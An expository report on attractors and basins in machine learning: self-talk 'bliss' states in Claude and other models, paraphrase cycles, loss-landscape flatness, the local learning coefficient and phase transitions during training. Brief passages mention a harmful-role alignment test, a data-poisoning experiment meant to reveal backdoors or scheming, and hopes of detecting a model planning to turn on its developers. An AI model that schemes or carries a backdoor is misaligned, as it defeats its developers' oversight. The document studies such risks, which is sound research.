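Some conversations reached the bliss state from a very different starting point. In automated tests of alignment and corrigibility, researchers gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13% of the interactions entered the state within 50 turns. In one, Claude started by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended by writing Buddhist phrases. By comparison, most conversations that began with an open-ended greeting entered the state within 30 turns. The fraction that reaches the state therefore depends on which starting points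 the researchers choose, as does the basin stability of a climate model.

Reaching the final state also depends partly on an experimenter keeping the conversation going. When researchers let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, the copies stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the emoji or the silence.

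The finding comes from an assessment of model welfare, that is, of whether an AI system's own interests might matter morally. Anthropic wrote that it was not confident that such analyses reveal anything meaningful about Claude's moral status. It did not define "attractor", measure a basin, or claim that the model felt bliss.

### Mutual amplification

The main explanation is that each model slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, so a small bias builds up over many turns. Ko and Geiping credit this idea to the writer Scott Alexander. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Alexander also suggested that the bias came from Claude's training. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the most natural character with those traits was "kind of a hippie".

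Suppose, for illustration, that each reply makes the spiritual tone 10% stronger. After seven replies the tone has roughly doubled, and after thirty it is about 17 times as strong, which would fit the difference between the conversations that ended early and those that ran on. Suppose instead that one of the copies talks to a partner whose replies weaken the tone by 15%. Each exchange then multiplies the tone's strength by 1.1 × 0.85, or about 0.94, so the tone fades. A partner who keeps returning to an assigned task might have this effect.

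Amplification explains why a conversation between two copies of a model leaves its ordinary state, but not why it settles into another. A quantity that grows by 10% at every step grows without limit, so something else must stop the growth. One possibility is that the replies become hard to intensify further, as when a message is a single emoji. Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as still poorly understood.

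### Paraphrases that settle into a cycle

Three months before Anthropic's report, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler process in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They asked a model to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The dynamical system is explicit here, since the state is the current text and the map takes each text to the model's paraphrase of it.

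Although a sentence can have a huge number of paraphrases, the model alternated between two wordings, so each text closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated how much editing would turn each text into the one two rounds before it, as a fraction of its length. They averaged these fractions and subtracted the result from one, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. By the same edit measure, an ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, so a model that produced fresh wording every time might score around 0.32.

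The paper attributes the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible. If the model naturally rewrites wording A as wording B, then A is probably also a natural way to rewrite B. This implies that other reversible tasks should produce cycles too, and they did. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.87 when models repeatedly polished, clarified or formalized a text, or translated it back and forth. The explanation also implies that the cycle should lengthen if the model sees its previous paraphrase as well as the current one and is told to differ from both. When this was tested, the cycle grew to three steps. Because the explanation correctly predicts results beyond the pattern that prompted it, it comes closer to a formal model than anything else in this literature.

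The cycle also persisted when Wang and colleagues changed the map, either by picking one of four prompts at random in each round or by alternating among four models.

### The basin separation score

Ko and Geiping studied freer exchanges, in which pairs of language models debated 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. The debaters were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but its list of models used has ten and its table of separation scores has eight. One of the eight, Claude Opus, took part only in ten-turn conversations.

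Ko and Geiping gave each reply a position using a program that represents the meaning of a text as 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic so that they could compare debates on different topics. The self-play debates started in a shared region and drifted apart, and each model's final replies tended to end up in a separate area. Ko and Geiping call these areas "attractor-like basins", by analogy with dynamical systems. Strictly, such an area would be the attractor, and its basin would be all the openings that lead there.

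Ko and Geiping measured how distinct each model's region is with a basin separation score. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own final replies from their centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. All are above one, which they take as evidence that each model has a region separate from its nearest neighbour's.

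But the formula can't give a score below one. The average squared distance from a cloud of points to anything else includes the cloud's own spread, which contributes exactly one after the division. Two models whose final replies had the same centre and the same spread would score two, and four of the eight models score less than that. Nemotron's nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash. The published figures imply that their centres are about 0.34 apart, while a typical Nemotron reply lies about 0.61 from Nemotron's own centre. Clouds this close can still be distinct in 384 dimensions, but the score doesn't show that these two are.

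Other checks give better support. Ko and Geiping calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score was 0.07 with the final replies grouped by model and −0.03 with them grouped by topic. A score of 0.07 indicates weak clustering, but random relabelling almost never produced one as high. Replies from different models also separated when both speakers had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions, and a different embedding program gave broadly similar results.

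One would also expect an attractor to bring different conversations closer together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread of replies across topics fell for only three of the eight models, including a 40% drop for Gemini Flash. It rose for the other five and more than doubled for Claude Opus. These increases rule out the simplest picture, in which every conversation moves towards the same point, but they don't rule out an attractor large enough to contain that much variety.

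### The pull between different models

In debates between different models, some models moved much more than others. For each debater, Ko and Geiping drew a line from its own self-play ending to its partner's and measured how far along that line it finished in the mixed debate. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds. Haiku also changed how its partners wrote. In a debate about phones in schools, its output turned from the topic to whether the two speakers had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash Lite soon began to produce similar comments on the conversation.

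Some of this pull may be a statistical effect. A single self-play ending is a noisy sample, so if it falls unusually far from the partner's ending, the next conversation will probably end nearer, whoever the partner is. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the pull, because Gemini Flash had the tightest cluster and still moved 54% of the way.

Models can also move closer in this space without agreeing. When Grok argued for and against a proposition, its replies on the two sides became similar in style, but its stated opinions remained different.

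### Bliss in other models

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen's *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) combined Anthropic's open-ended set-up with Ko and Geiping's way of mapping replies. Seven models each held five 60-message conversations with copies of themselves. A Claude model judged which of six phases each conversation was in, and the last two phases counted as spiritual bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those two phases before the halfway point and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 spent most of their conversations in earlier phases. Some models from other companies therefore reach the state too, though not every Anthropic model does.

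Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted the phase's rate of change against the phase itself. In the bliss phases the rate approached zero, which they describe as consistent with a stable fixed point. But a conversation in phase six has no higher phase to move to, so its rate of change can only be zero or negative. The more informative result is that these conversations didn't return to lower phases.

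The scale also measures progress toward only one end state. In one Grok conversation, the two copies became absorbed in a lawsuit and opened message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The judge put this conversation in phase one, the opening phase, but it may well have settled too, in a state the scale doesn't cover.

All five standard DeepSeek conversations, which opened with "Hello!", reached the bliss state, but none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did. This is the clearest sign so far that the basin has a boundary, although three conversations is a very small sample and longer ones might have reached the state eventually. The result also counts against Lopez-Sola and colleagues' suggestion that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt.

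### Would a disturbed conversation return?

These studies show that conversations often settle into recognizable patterns. To show that such a pattern is an attractor, researchers would also have to disturb a settled conversation slightly and see it return to the pattern, which none of the studies described here does.

Wang and colleagues came closest, by altering 5% of the text at the end of every round. The periodicity score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. The alternation therefore persisted despite constant interference. But because the interference never stopped, they couldn't observe whether the model would return to its old cycle when left undisturbed. The score also doesn't show whether the model returned to the old pair of wordings or moved to a new pair. If each alteration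 just shifted the model to a neighbouring cycle, no single cycle would be an attractor, just as no single swing of a frictionless pendulum is one. The set of all such cycles might still be an attractor.

In a mixed debate the disturbance is permanent, because the other model replies at every turn. Lopez-Sola and colleagues interrupted settled conversations, in a sense, by adding survey questions to the end of finished dialogues. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 questions about its worldview when the dialogue was still in context, but answered all of them without it. However, the researchers sent each question separately and didn't let the dialogue resume, so they couldn't see whether it would have returned to its earlier course.

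A proper test would take little compute. Researchers could let two copies of a model reach the bliss state, insert one message about something else, such as a request to check a calculation, and let the copies continue. They would then count how many conversations returned to the bliss state within, say, 20 turns, and repeat the experiment with increasingly long interruptions. The short interruptions would test whether the state is an attractor, and the long ones would show roughly how far its basin extends.

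The test would need care because a model's next reply depends on everything in its context window, not only on the last message. Since the transcript keeps growing, a conversation can return to an earlier state only in some summary of that state, such as its phase or the position of its latest reply. A model might also go back to spiritual language simply because it was copying earlier messages. Repeating the test with the earlier messages deleted would show how much of the return came from copying.

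### Uses in welfare and multi-agent research

Two copies of Claude had ended their conversations with each other at turn seven on average, so Anthropic used that turn as a cutoff in another welfare experiment. Its researchers let Claude end conversations with 850 simulated users and counted how often it did so before turn seven. Claude was most likely to leave when users asked for harmful content and least likely to leave during ordinary work such as coding.

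The researchers also showed Claude transcripts of the bliss conversations, and it described them as positive, joyous states that might be a form of wellbeing, if they involved any experience. This is weak evidence about welfare because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it trained its models to help users rather than to report accurately on their internal states.

Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding as earlier work on attractor states, and hope their own results will help people predict and monitor groups of AI agents that work with little supervision. If the pull between models is real, testing an agent alone may not show how it will behave with a more influential partner.

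Lopez-Sola and colleagues build on both studies and ask whether the bliss state makes models safer. After talking to copies of themselves, models gave more safe responses to hazardous science questions, and the gains were larger after conversations that had reached bliss. But those conversations came largely from different models than the ones that didn't reach bliss, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the gains. For future work, they suggest fine-tuning a model into the state that such a conversation leaves it in, so that any gain in safety would outlast the conversation.

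## Wide basins in the loss landscape

When a network trains, the state that changes is its list of weights, rather than a text as in a conversation between chatbots. Alignment writers discussing training often mix the two meanings of "basin" distinguished earlier. The basin of attraction is the region from which training flows to a minimum, and the flat basin is the region of low error around that minimum. If the loss landscape were real terrain, the flat basin would be a lake and the basin of attraction would be all the land that drains into it. A small flat basin can therefore have a very large basin of attraction.

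"Basin" can mean either a low-loss region of parameter space or the set of starting points from which training leads to that region. Predicting what a network will learn requires knowing about the set of starting points, because training starts from random weights. But measuring that set directly means training the network many times from different starting points. A single trained network is enough to study the low-loss region, so researchers have mostly studied low-loss regions and hoped that training reaches large ones from large sets of starting points. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state the distinction in a footnote, where they reserve "basin" for "the entire region of parameter space that flows towards a low-loss region", but later in the paper they use the word for the low-loss region itself.

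### Flat minima

Interest in flatness is older than alignment research. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Flat Minima* (1997), called a minimum flat if it belongs to a large, connected region of weights over which the error hardly changes. They argued that flat minima correspond to simple networks, meaning networks whose weights take little information to record. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without raising the error, one decimal digit is enough to record it, whereas a weight that has to lie between 0.50314 and 0.50316 takes five. A network that takes fewer digits to record has less room to store accidents of the training data, so it should generalize better, making fewer mistakes on new data.

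In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues found a similar pattern in modern networks. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), Huang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that training with large batches (many examples per step) led to sharper minima, which generalized poorly. Their intuition is that at a sharp minimum, a classifier's boundaries between classes pass close to the training examples, so a small change in the weights puts some examples on the wrong side. A boundary farther from the training examples is also less likely to misclassify new ones.

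Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on how the network is written down. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so that an input x gives the output w1 × w2 × x. If the correct output is x itself, a suitable loss is

(w1 w2 − 1)².

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and give the same output for every possible input, so they must generalize equally well. Where the loss is zero, its curvature is 2w2² in the w1 direction and 2w1² in the w2 direction. The sum of these curvatures is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.01 to w2 raises the loss to 0.0001 at (1, 1) and to 0.01 at (10, 0.1). The point (1000, 0.001) also gives the same function, but the sum there is two million.

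The same trick works in many real networks. Their units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so multiplying a unit's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer by ten and dividing all the weights coming out of it by ten therefore leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that this kind of rescaling can turn any minimum with some curvature into an equivalent one whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high.

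Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition used the size of the region instead of its curvature, but that size can be infinite. In the example, the loss stays below 0.0001 as long as w2 lies in an interval of width 0.02/w1. This strip gets thinner as w1 grows, but its area between w1 = 1 and w1 = R is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of R, which has no upper limit. Dinh and colleagues show that in networks of this kind the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, apart from degenerate cases, so by this definition every such minimum is equally flat.

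They did not dispute that, among minima found by standard training, the flatter ones tend to generalize better. This is compatible with their objection because training doesn't visit all equivalent points equally often. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w1² − w2² constant, so a network that starts with two positive weights of similar size will end near (1, 1), not near (10, 0.1). Curvature can therefore be a useful sign of generalization among networks trained in the usual way, even though it can't by itself be the reason they generalize.

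One response, proposed in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019), was a modified measure of flatness that doesn't change when the network is rewritten. Such a correction might multiply each curvature by the square of its own weight, which in the worked example gives a sum of 4 at both points.

### The hope of predicting what networks learn

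*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) brought the subject to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, in May 2022. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained the appeal in a comment. Some people thought training was more likely to find flat basins because they are in some sense bigger. If so, understanding flatness might help predict what kind of behaviour training produces, such as whether a system is deceptive. Shah had seen some evidence for the premise but didn't find it conclusive.

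Hebbar starts by counting constraints. Suppose a network has N weights and must give the right answer, a single number, on k training examples. Each example usually removes one degree of freedom, so the perfect solutions form a surface with N − k dimensions. With three weights and two examples, that surface is a curve. But if the network discards the information that distinguishes the two examples, together they remove only one degree of freedom. The solutions then form a two-dimensional sheet, with an extra direction in which the weights can move without increasing the loss. Hebbar therefore expected networks that discard information to sit in flatter basins. *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, a related post, argues for the claim in its title.

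Hebbar writes that, all else being equal, a higher-dimensional set of solutions "should drain a larger region of parameter space". The post gives no proof of this, and Hebbar's early experiments went against it. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the dimension of the solution set did not predict well which solution training would find. As the number of spare weights grew, training became less likely to find the extra-flat solutions. Hebbar guessed that this was because basins that were less flat had become more available. Many small solution sets can together drain more of parameter space than one large set, and Hebbar later named the number of solution sets as the most important thing Hebbar had neglected in the post.

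Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, objected that counting flat directions isn't enough to find a volume, because the volume also depends on how steep the remaining directions are. A third commenter pointed out that the mathematics consisted of standard facts about smooth functions, and said they would be surprised if it led to a non-trivial discovery about deep learning. Hebbar has since said that the post did not hold up well.

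### Counting the weights below a tolerance

A better measure starts from the volume of weights whose loss is below a small tolerance e. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below e when w lies between −e^(1/2) and e^(1/2), so the volume is 2e^(1/2). For the loss w⁴, it is 2e^(1/4). At e = 0.0001, the volumes are 0.02 and 0.2, so the volume for w⁴ is 10 times larger. At e = 0.00000001, they are 0.0002 and 0.02, so it is 100 times larger.

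The exponent is the local learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the region is roomier. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the general law near a minimum:

V(e) ≈ c e^λ (−log e)^(m−1).

Here λ is the coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number that usually makes only a minor correction. When m is 1, λ is also the number of extra bits of information needed to halve a small error. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined a version of the coefficient for the whole weight space in 2001, long before the alignment posts, as part of what became singular learning theory. Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and describe their version as a refinement of earlier measures of "basin broadness".

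Curvature alone can't show how a basin's volume depends on e, the height above the minimum at which the basin is cut off. Both w⁴ and w⁶ have zero curvature at zero, but their coefficients, which are the exponents of e in the volume, are 1/4 and 1/6. For an ordinary minimum in d dimensions, a formula gives the volume as a constant times e^(d/2), divided by the square root of the product of the principal curvatures. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that this formula breaks down at a degenerate minimum, where at least one of these curvatures is zero. Neural networks have many such minima because their weights can change in many ways without changing what the networks compute. The loss w1² + w2² has a coefficient of 1, as the formula predicts, but w1²w2⁴ has a coefficient of only 1/4.

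The coefficient also avoids Dinh's objection. Near (1, 1), the weights with (w1 w2 − 1)² below 0.0001 form a strip about 0.014 wide. Near (10, 0.1), the strip is only 0.002 wide. If the tolerance becomes a hundred times smaller, both strips become ten times narrower, so the coefficient is 1/2 at both points. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters the coefficient. Such a change can alter the volume at any particular tolerance, but it stretches or squeezes volumes near the minimum only by a bounded factor, which affects c and not λ.

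Avoiding the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found requires counting only weights within some distance of the minimum. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that this distance is a choice. Increasing it can lower the coefficient but never raise it. For the loss w1²w2⁴, a small disc around the point (0, 1) gives a coefficient of 1/2, while a disc with a radius above 1 gives 1/4 because it includes points where w2 is zero.

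### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can count low-loss weights in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when the weights move around near the minimum. They sample nearby weights, favouring those with low loss, and calculate

estimate = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the minimum),

where n is the number of training examples. If the loss is w², theory gives an average rise of (1/2)(log n)/n, so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴ the average rise is half as large and the estimate is 1/4. The usual sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is gradient descent with added noise and a pull that keeps the weights near their starting point.

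The best test uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. They are too simple to be useful in practice, but mathematicians can calculate their coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates that agreed well with theory for networks of up to 100 million weights. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more momentum each led to a lower estimated coefficient and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This fits the earlier finding about batch size, and the estimates don't rely on curvature. However, the true coefficients of ResNet18 are unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing runs.

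These estimates can be unreliable. Existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume that the slope of the loss doesn't grow too fast, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this assumption. They also tested SGLD at points where they knew the exact coefficient. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. It could also get the average right at certain step sizes, but a significant fraction of those runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD did better, and it failed in an obvious way when its step size was too large. On part of a small language model, plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning.

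Other sampler settings also affect the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the coefficient of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the sampler. The estimate varied systematically with the strength of the pull towards the starting point, so estimates are comparable only if researchers keep such settings fixed. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common way to choose the step size by finding a range where changing it makes no difference. This is a sensible check, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Estimates can also be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. Lau and colleagues explain that this happens when the sampler moves into a region with lower loss than the supposed minimum, and they removed such cases from the ResNet18 results by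 hand.

Even a perfect estimate of the coefficient would not show whether a network had learned something simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight, w, between 0 and 1. At w = 1 it computes a simple function, and at w = 0 it looks up answers in a random table. Because the formula mixes the two using the eighth power of w, the coefficient is 1/2 for the simple function but only 1/16 for the random table. The coefficient therefore reflects what is easy for a particular model to represent. Lau and colleagues suspect that in real neural networks this is closer to simplicity in the ordinary sense, but they leave the question open.

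Alignment researchers now use the coefficient mainly to study what networks have learned and to find stages of training. Jesse Hoogland, director of the research organization Timaeus, told Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that the coefficient seems to track memorization. In small language models, attention heads (components that move information between words) had higher coefficients if they had memorized more short word patterns. Hoogland hopes that a better theory will one day make it possible to tell whether a model is planning to turn on its developers. Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, in which weights are sampled in proportion to how well they fit the data and prior assumptions. Researchers are still studying how far its predictions carry over to gradient descent.

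### The volume of a trained network

The coefficient leaves out the constant c, which can matter a great deal at any tolerance that occurs in practice. For example, the loss (1000w)⁴ has a lower coefficient than w², which suggests a wider valley, but its valley is wider only at tolerances below 10⁻¹². At a tolerance of 0.0001, it is a hundred times narrower.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the basin's volume directly. They measure the region of weight settings around a trained network that give nearly the same outputs, as judged by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To keep the volume finite, they weight each setting by how likely the network's random initialization is to produce it. The result is the chance that randomly drawn weights would land in this region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance at about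 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is nearly twelve decimal digits for each of the model's 31 million weights.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a basin's size by picking random directions, measuring how far the weights can move in each before the behaviour changes too much, and raising that distance to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a distance 1% longer than another counts for about 10^134,000 times as much. A modest sample will almost certainly miss the directions with the longest distances, so the simple estimate is far too low. They improve it by sampling more often in directions that appear flat from the training algorithm's records, but they still treat the result as a lower bound and don't know how close it is to the true size.

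The estimates did behave as expected in one test. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to fit the same data while doing badly on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network generalized worse and ended up with a smaller volume. They could detect the difference in volume without the poison set, so they hope such estimates might eventually reveal backdoors or scheming. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, so a comparison made too early would have wrongly suggested that it generalized better.

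Pythia's estimated volume scaled as the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights, as it would at a minimum with no degeneracy. This seems hard to reconcile with singular learning theory. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their use of KL divergence or of the initialization probabilities may be responsible. The sampling could also contribute, because a random direction is almost never perfectly flat, even if many perfectly flat directions exist.

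They also give the clearest account of how the lake relates to the catchment. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss, one of which generalizes better. Then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B],

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, and density is the factor by which training raises that probability above the chance of landing there at random. If A has a million times the volume of B but B has a hundred times the density, training is ten thousand times more likely to end in A. The "volume hypothesis" holds that differences in volume usually outweigh differences in density. Inferring what training will produce from the number of possible goals, as some arguments about AI risk do, also requires an assumption about density.

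Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but the poisoning experiment measures only the volume of each region, not how often ordinary training would end there. They suggest testing the hypothesis properly by estimating the volume of the starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, which would measure the basin of attraction.

Work on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) uses the flat region more directly. According to Paper Notes' *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, larger language models have basins within which changes to the weights do little harm and outside which performance collapses. The paper uses the basin's radius to limit how much damage fine-tuning can do, including damage to a model's safety training. Dinh's objection has less force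 here, because fine-tuning starts from one particular set of weights and the radius is measured in the same coordinates. The argument also doesn't require any link between the flat region and the basin of attraction, because the model is already in the flat region when fine-tuning starts.

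## Phase transitions during training

During training, a network's error sometimes stays almost level for a long time and then drops. Researchers often call this drop a "phase transition" or "phase change". In 2023 some alignment researchers built a research programme on this term. They could draw on a theory that gives the term an exact meaning, but the theory describes a kind of learning that differs from the way engineers train networks.

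### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known example in language models comes from Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied how models learn to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part (in-context learning). The paper measured this ability as a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage (a token is a word or part of a word) minus its loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of the gain appeared during a short period early in training, and the training loss had a visible bump at the same point.

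The models formed "induction heads" during this period. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. To find these heads, Olsson and colleagues gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying was the only useful strategy. They analysed 34 models and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to that time too. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

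Olsson and colleagues thought the phase change might matter for safety, because dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly. They used "phase change" as a label for a quick change in their score, which is an operational measure. Their argument doesn't require a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is a similar but longer delay. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small network to add numbers modulo a prime, so that sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network's accuracy on the training sums reaches 100% early, while its accuracy on sums it has never seen stays poor for a long time and then jumps.

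The change inside the network can be much more gradual than the visible jump. In networks trained on modular addition, researchers can watch the parts of the eventual solution develop before the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the jump as "a delayed readout of a slow internal change".

### A programme built on transitions

The research agenda *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, published in 2023, proposed finding and studying phase transitions as the units of learning. Most interpretability research examines a finished network, but researchers following this agenda would observe a network throughout training, detect each transition and work out what structure had formed during it. Timaeus, founded the same year, took up the agenda.

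The announcement of Timaeus treated it as established that phase transitions occur in training, but said that nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. A reader questioned whether their existence was established, writing that many networks larger than toy models had S-shaped loss curves, but that none of these curves was clearly a phase transition as physicists use the term. The reader suspected that the curve for induction heads had nothing to do with a change in the minimum of some energy.

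Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, replied that people were using the term for two different things. In a Bayesian phase transition, the probability a Bayesian learner assigns to weights shifts suddenly from one region of weights to another as the number of training examples passes a critical value. In a dynamical transition, the weights are influenced during training first by one critical point of the loss (a point where the slope is zero) and then by another. Murfet said that the first kind was a first-order phase transition in the sense of statistical physics, that the second belonged to the theory of dynamical systems, and that the link between them was "not obvious".

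Nobody has yet established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toy models, though they probably exist. People who write "phase transition" would be clearer if they said whether they meant an S-shaped curve or something more precise.

### An S-shaped curve from two factors

The reader's alternative explanation was that a curve can be S-shaped because two components have to grow together. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is 1. If the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, gradient descent with very small steps gives

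da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, neither changes quickly until the other has grown. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the equation becomes da/dt = a − a³, the worked example from the start of this report.

If both weights start at 0.01, the loss is 0.50. After 3.5 units of time it is still 0.41, but by 5.7 units it has fallen to 0.005. If both start at 0.0001 instead, the delay before the drop roughly doubles but the drop takes just as long, so it looks about twice as abrupt on a graph of the whole run. No control parameter changes during either run, and the attractors don't move. With only one weight and a loss of (1 − a)²/2, the loss has no plateau and falls fastest at the start.

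Murfet agreed that toy cases like this are dynamical transitions, because the weights stay near a critical point at zero for a while before leaving it. But the two equations above are enough to explain the curve without free energy.

Induction heads may work in a similar way, because each one depends on a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed A last time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers whose loss fell suddenly to near zero as induction heads formed. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. That connection had helped earlier in training, but by the end the first-layer heads were useful almost entirely through the second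 layer.

### Free energy and a critical sample size

In the Bayesian version, a learner that has seen n examples gives each possible set of weights w a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss of w on those examples. This has the same form as the probability of a configuration in physics, which is proportional to e^(−H/T), where H is the energy and T is the temperature. The loss corresponds to H, and n corresponds to 1/T.

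The probability of a region is the sum of these terms over all the weights in it. Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Weights whose loss is above L by much more than 1/n contribute very little, because the exponential is so small. By the volume law in the previous section, with a tolerance of 1/n, the remaining weights occupy a volume of about c(1/n)^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. The region's total is therefore roughly c n^(−λ) e^(−nL). The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total:

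F ≈ nL + λ log n,

leaving out a constant and some smaller terms. Watanabe proved a precise version for large n. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

Suppose that region A has a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 1, while region B has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 5. B fits the data better but is less roomy. The two free energies are equal when

0.02n + log n = 0.01n + 5 log n,

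or n = 400 log n, which gives n of about 3,230. With fewer examples the learner prefers A, and with more it prefers B. If these are the only two regions, B's share of the probability is about 12% at 3,000 examples and 91% at 3,500.

Taking the lower of the two free energies at each n gives a curve with a kink at 3,230, the mark of a first-order transition. The exact free energy adds up the contributions of both regions and is smooth, as it must be for a finite system, by Kadanoff's argument. The omitted constants also matter at realistic sample sizes. If they raised B's free energy by 5, the switch would come at about 3,800 examples instead of 3,230.

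This kind of switch requires a trade-off between the loss and the coefficient. If B had the lower value of both, then by this formula it would have the lower free energy at every sample size, and no switch would occur.

### The toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, compresses six numbers into two and is trained to recover all six. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the arrows tend to point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the inputs, while a hexagon represents all six.

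Chen and colleagues proved that such polygons are critical points of the loss, and calculated their losses and coefficients. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. Its coefficient is higher because it fixes three more numbers (two for the extra arrow and one for its bias), each adding one half. The formula therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the pentagon when it has few examples and the hexagon when it has many. A variant of the pentagon has the same coefficient as the hexagon but a higher loss, 0.0618, so the formula predicts that the learner will never prefer it to the hexagon. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution at different sample sizes, they found the main transition the theory had predicted.

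Chen and colleagues then trained the network in the ordinary way. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated coefficient jumped with each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The same polygons appeared during training. They proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that each dynamical transition has a Bayesian transition "standing behind" it. The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur in training.

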